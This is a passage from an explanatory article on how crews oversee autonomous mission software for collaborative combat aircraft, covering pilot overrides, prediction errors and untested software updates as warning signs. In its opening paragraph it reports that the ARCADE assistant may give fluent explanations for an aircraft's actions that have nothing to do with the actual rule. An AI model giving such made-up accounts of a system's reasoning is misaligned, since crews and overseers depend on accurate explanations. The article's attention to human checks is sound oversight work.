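The programme's leader, Andrew Heier, acknowledged that ARCADE shares the problems of public language models, such as made-up answers and bias. It might give a fluent reason for A's return home at 14:26 that had nothing to do with the actual rule. Crews should check an answer against the flight data before using it to change the plan. They should also use one clock for all recordings, since an error of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of two events.

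### Signs that the plan isn't ready

The most direct warning of a problem with the plan is that crews wrongly predict what the aircraft will do. These mistakes matter even when the aircraft behaves well, because pilots choose where to fly based on their predictions. If pilots keep making the same mistake after a second briefing, the planner should change the plan to match what they expect, or shorten it.

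Frequent overrides while the link works are another warning sign. Each one means the pilot thought the software was about to do the wrong thing, and nobody could have stepped in if the link had been lost. If a pilot overrides A once every 20 minutes on average, the chance of wanting to do so at least once in ten minutes without a link is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. Search's proposal to rate the software's reliability on each task would help show where the overrides cluster. A low count doesn't prove that the plan is good, because a pilot who has stopped checking will also override less. Helfrich said that pilots first wanted to control every detail, then asked to see less after watching the software succeed hundreds of times in simulation.

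A software update since the last rehearsal is the easiest sign to miss. Jensen hopes one day to report a problem after a flight, have the supplier fix it overnight and fly the new version the next morning. In February 2026 the Air Force switched a CCA from one company's mission software to another's during a flight. Fast updates are a great advantage when an opponent changes tactics, but 300 clean trials of the old version don't establish a failure rate for the new one. The crew should check that the aircraft has the version they rehearsed with and, if it doesn't, rerun at least the 105 simulated cases before take-off. If the software can change in flight, the team has to rehearse the fallback plan with every version that might be running when the link drops.
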